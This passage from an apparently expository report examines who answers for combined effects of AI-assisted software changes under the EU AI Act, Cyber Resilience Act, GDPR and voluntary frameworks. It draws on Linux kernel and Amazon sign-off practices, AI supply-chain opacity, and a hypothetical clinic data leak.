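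The cumulative reading seems to me to fit the law's purpose better, because otherwise a company could avoid a new assessment by dividing one large change into 12 small ones. Even under the separate reading, providers would still have to deal with an 8-point gap that made the tool non-compliant, because Article 9 requires them to manage risk throughout a system's life. The main thing they might avoid is the formal reassessment that should have revealed the gap.

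### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices that companies supply on the EU market. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer:

| Kind of duty | What the manufacturer must do |
| --- | --- |
| Record | Keep a bill of materials that lists at least the product's top-level dependencies |
| Pass on information | Report security flaws in a component to whoever makes or maintains it, and report serious problems to the authorities |
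| Assess | Assess the product's cybersecurity risks, keep the assessment up to date, and check that third-party components do not compromise the product |

Manufacturers have had to report to the authorities since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe security incident has occurred, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027.

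For cybersecurity, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets a clearer duty to assess the whole product than anything in the AI Act, because it makes the manufacturer responsible for the finished product, including the components it chose. The manufacturer must also check those components, even when they are free and open-source software. If it finds a flaw in one, it has to tell the maintainer, whereas the AI Act doesn't clearly require anyone to tell the original provider about a modification.

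The required records may still lack the detail needed for a recall, because a list of top-level dependencies can include a model but omit the one it was derived from. Manufacturers also don't have to publish their bills of materials, so a customer that hears about a flaw in a base model may have to ask every supplier whether its products are affected.

The definition of a substantial modification is close to the AI Act's. According to Schnurr, the test in draft Commission guidance is whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks, in ways the original risk assessment did not anticipate. Using the original assessment as the baseline again favours a cumulative reading, although the guidance applies the test to individual updates.

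The Cyber Resilience Act also links responsibility to how far a change reaches. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's product and supplies the result takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it affected, or for the whole product if the modification affects the whole product's security. A similar rule for AI systems would help in the hospital, though somebody would first have to discover that A's update affected C.

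### Voluntary guidance on AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also recommends testing agents together as well as separately, the step the clinic's reviewers missed. The framework is voluntary, so each organisation has to decide who runs the joint test and when to repeat it.

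The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It calls for organisations to map the risks of every component of a system, including third-party software and data, and to keep monitoring them. It predates most current agents, and NIST began separate work on standards for agents in 2026. Like Singapore's guidance, the framework can inform a contract or an internal rule, but it does not legally require anyone to reassess a system after a particular change.

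### Sign-off rules inside organisations

An organisation can name the responsible person more precisely than a law can. In the Linux kernel, the human submitter answers for each patch, including any code that a model wrote. The kernel's documentation also requires AI assistants that find and fix bugs to state explicitly if they could not build or test a fix, so the submitter knows the limits of the work. The assistants must never send anything themselves.

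This is a strong rule for individual patches, but no submitter signs for a combination of two. The kernel project tests combinations separately by merging pending work from many maintainers into a shared development tree, called linux-next, before release. This finds many conflicts, but it does not make one person answerable for every pair of patches, which would be impossible in a project that accepts thousands of changes per release.

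Amazon's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide what should trigger a sign-off. Its retail site had several outages in early March, including one that lasted six hours. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Treadwell reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes.

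Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the incident to user error and to systems that let the error affect more than it should have.

The internal documents seem to have been less definite. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the newspaper had seen two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. One listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but Amazon removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail site. Both accounts of the sign-off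 rule could be accurate if Treadwell proposed it and Amazon never adopted it, but the public evidence doesn't show whether that happened.

A rule about AI-written code would not have applied to the wiki incident, because a person made the change. A rule about AI-assisted changes would have applied only if the engineer had reported using the AI's advice, and even then a senior engineer who didn't know the wiki was out of date might have approved the change. If the advice had linked to the wiki page and shown when it was last updated, either engineer would have had a reason to check it.

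Sign-off could also depend on what a change can affect. After a separate incident at its cloud business, AWS, Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. Such a rule applies whether or not an engineer used AI, so nobody has to establish who wrote what. The clinic could similarly require a second review of any proposal that copies patient data or sends files outside.

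### When suppliers keep lineage confidential

Whoever assesses the whole system needs information from suppliers. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, found that 78% of workshop participants said their organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chains. It also found that 28% said their organisations had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance. Only 18 people from 13 organisations completed the survey, and the percentages match 14 and 5 people. They are useful as examples of the problem but not as estimates for the whole economy.

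Plexal and GCSCC describe several causes. A company that uses a model through an online service may see little of the model's training data or of how the supplier updates the model. Suppliers may outsource data labelling, which makes errors hard to trace. Employees may use AI tools without telling their employer. When public and private organisations share models or data, contracts may leave it unclear who handles an incident.

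Some information about components is missing because of poor record-keeping, but suppliers may also keep good records private to protect trade secrets or avoid liability. Article 25 of the AI Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information when an original provider hands over material to a new one. The Act doesn't explain how to proceed if the information the new provider needs is itself secret.

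Even a supplier willing to share may lack a suitable format. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, the existing frameworks for signed records, can't represent AI lineage that has several parents and crosses organisations. They also cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. Users could not return to the older version, and because there was no public list of changes, they could learn about the change only by testing the model again.

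A customer can sometimes get the information it needs without seeing the full lineage. Suppose the supplier of model F will not reveal that F comes from model B. The contract could require the supplier to tell customers about a safety flaw in any of F's ancestors within two days of learning of it. The customer would then know that it had to retest F, though it might not know what to look for. An independent assessor could inspect the supplier's records in confidence to check that the supplier knows F's ancestry.

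This arrangement would help with inherited flaws but less with interactions, because the supplier of F doesn't know what else the customer has installed. The customer has to provide that information.

### Who had to notice the clinic's leak?

The AI Act's high-risk rules would probably not apply to the clinic's software. They cover certain AI systems, and ordinary appointment software does not become an AI system just because a model wrote some of its code. The clinic would also not be a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act if it developed the software only for its own use. But a vendor that sold the software to clinics would have to assess the security of the whole product, including the combined effects of P1 and P2.

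If the clinic is in the EU, the more relevant law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The clinic decides why and how the software uses patients' data, which makes it the "controller". It has to protect the data and record the kinds of data it holds and the kinds of recipients it shares them with. If its use of the data needed a formal impact assessment, the clinic also has to review that assessment when the risk changes. So the clinic had the legal duty to prevent the leak, whoever or whatever wrote P1 and P2.

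That still doesn't identify a person at the clinic. These are the people and organisations that might have noticed:

| Party | What it knew or could see | What it was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's developer | Possibly the agent's sessions | Which proposals the clinic accepted, and what the folder held |
| P1's reviewer | Contact details would go into the folder | P2 would send the folder outside |
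| P2's reviewer | The folder would go to the support firm | P1 would change its contents |
| P3's reviewer | The transfer already existed | The folder now held contact details |
| The support firm | Contact details were arriving with the logs | Whether the clinic had intended to send them |
| The clinic as a whole | Both proposals, the folder and the transfer settings | A person whose job was to compare them |

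The support firm was the only outside party that could see the result directly. A contract could require it to report unexpected personal data, and the GDPR requires a firm that handles personal data for a controller to report a breach without undue delay. But the firm could report the problem only after the data had left the clinic.

The clinic had all the information it needed to prevent the leak, and no supplier was withholding any of it as a trade secret. It could make one engineer responsible for patient data across the whole system and require that engineer's approval whenever a proposal copies such data, sends files outside or changes an existing transfer. All three proposals would then reach the same person. For P2, the engineer would need to open the folder to check what it held at that moment.
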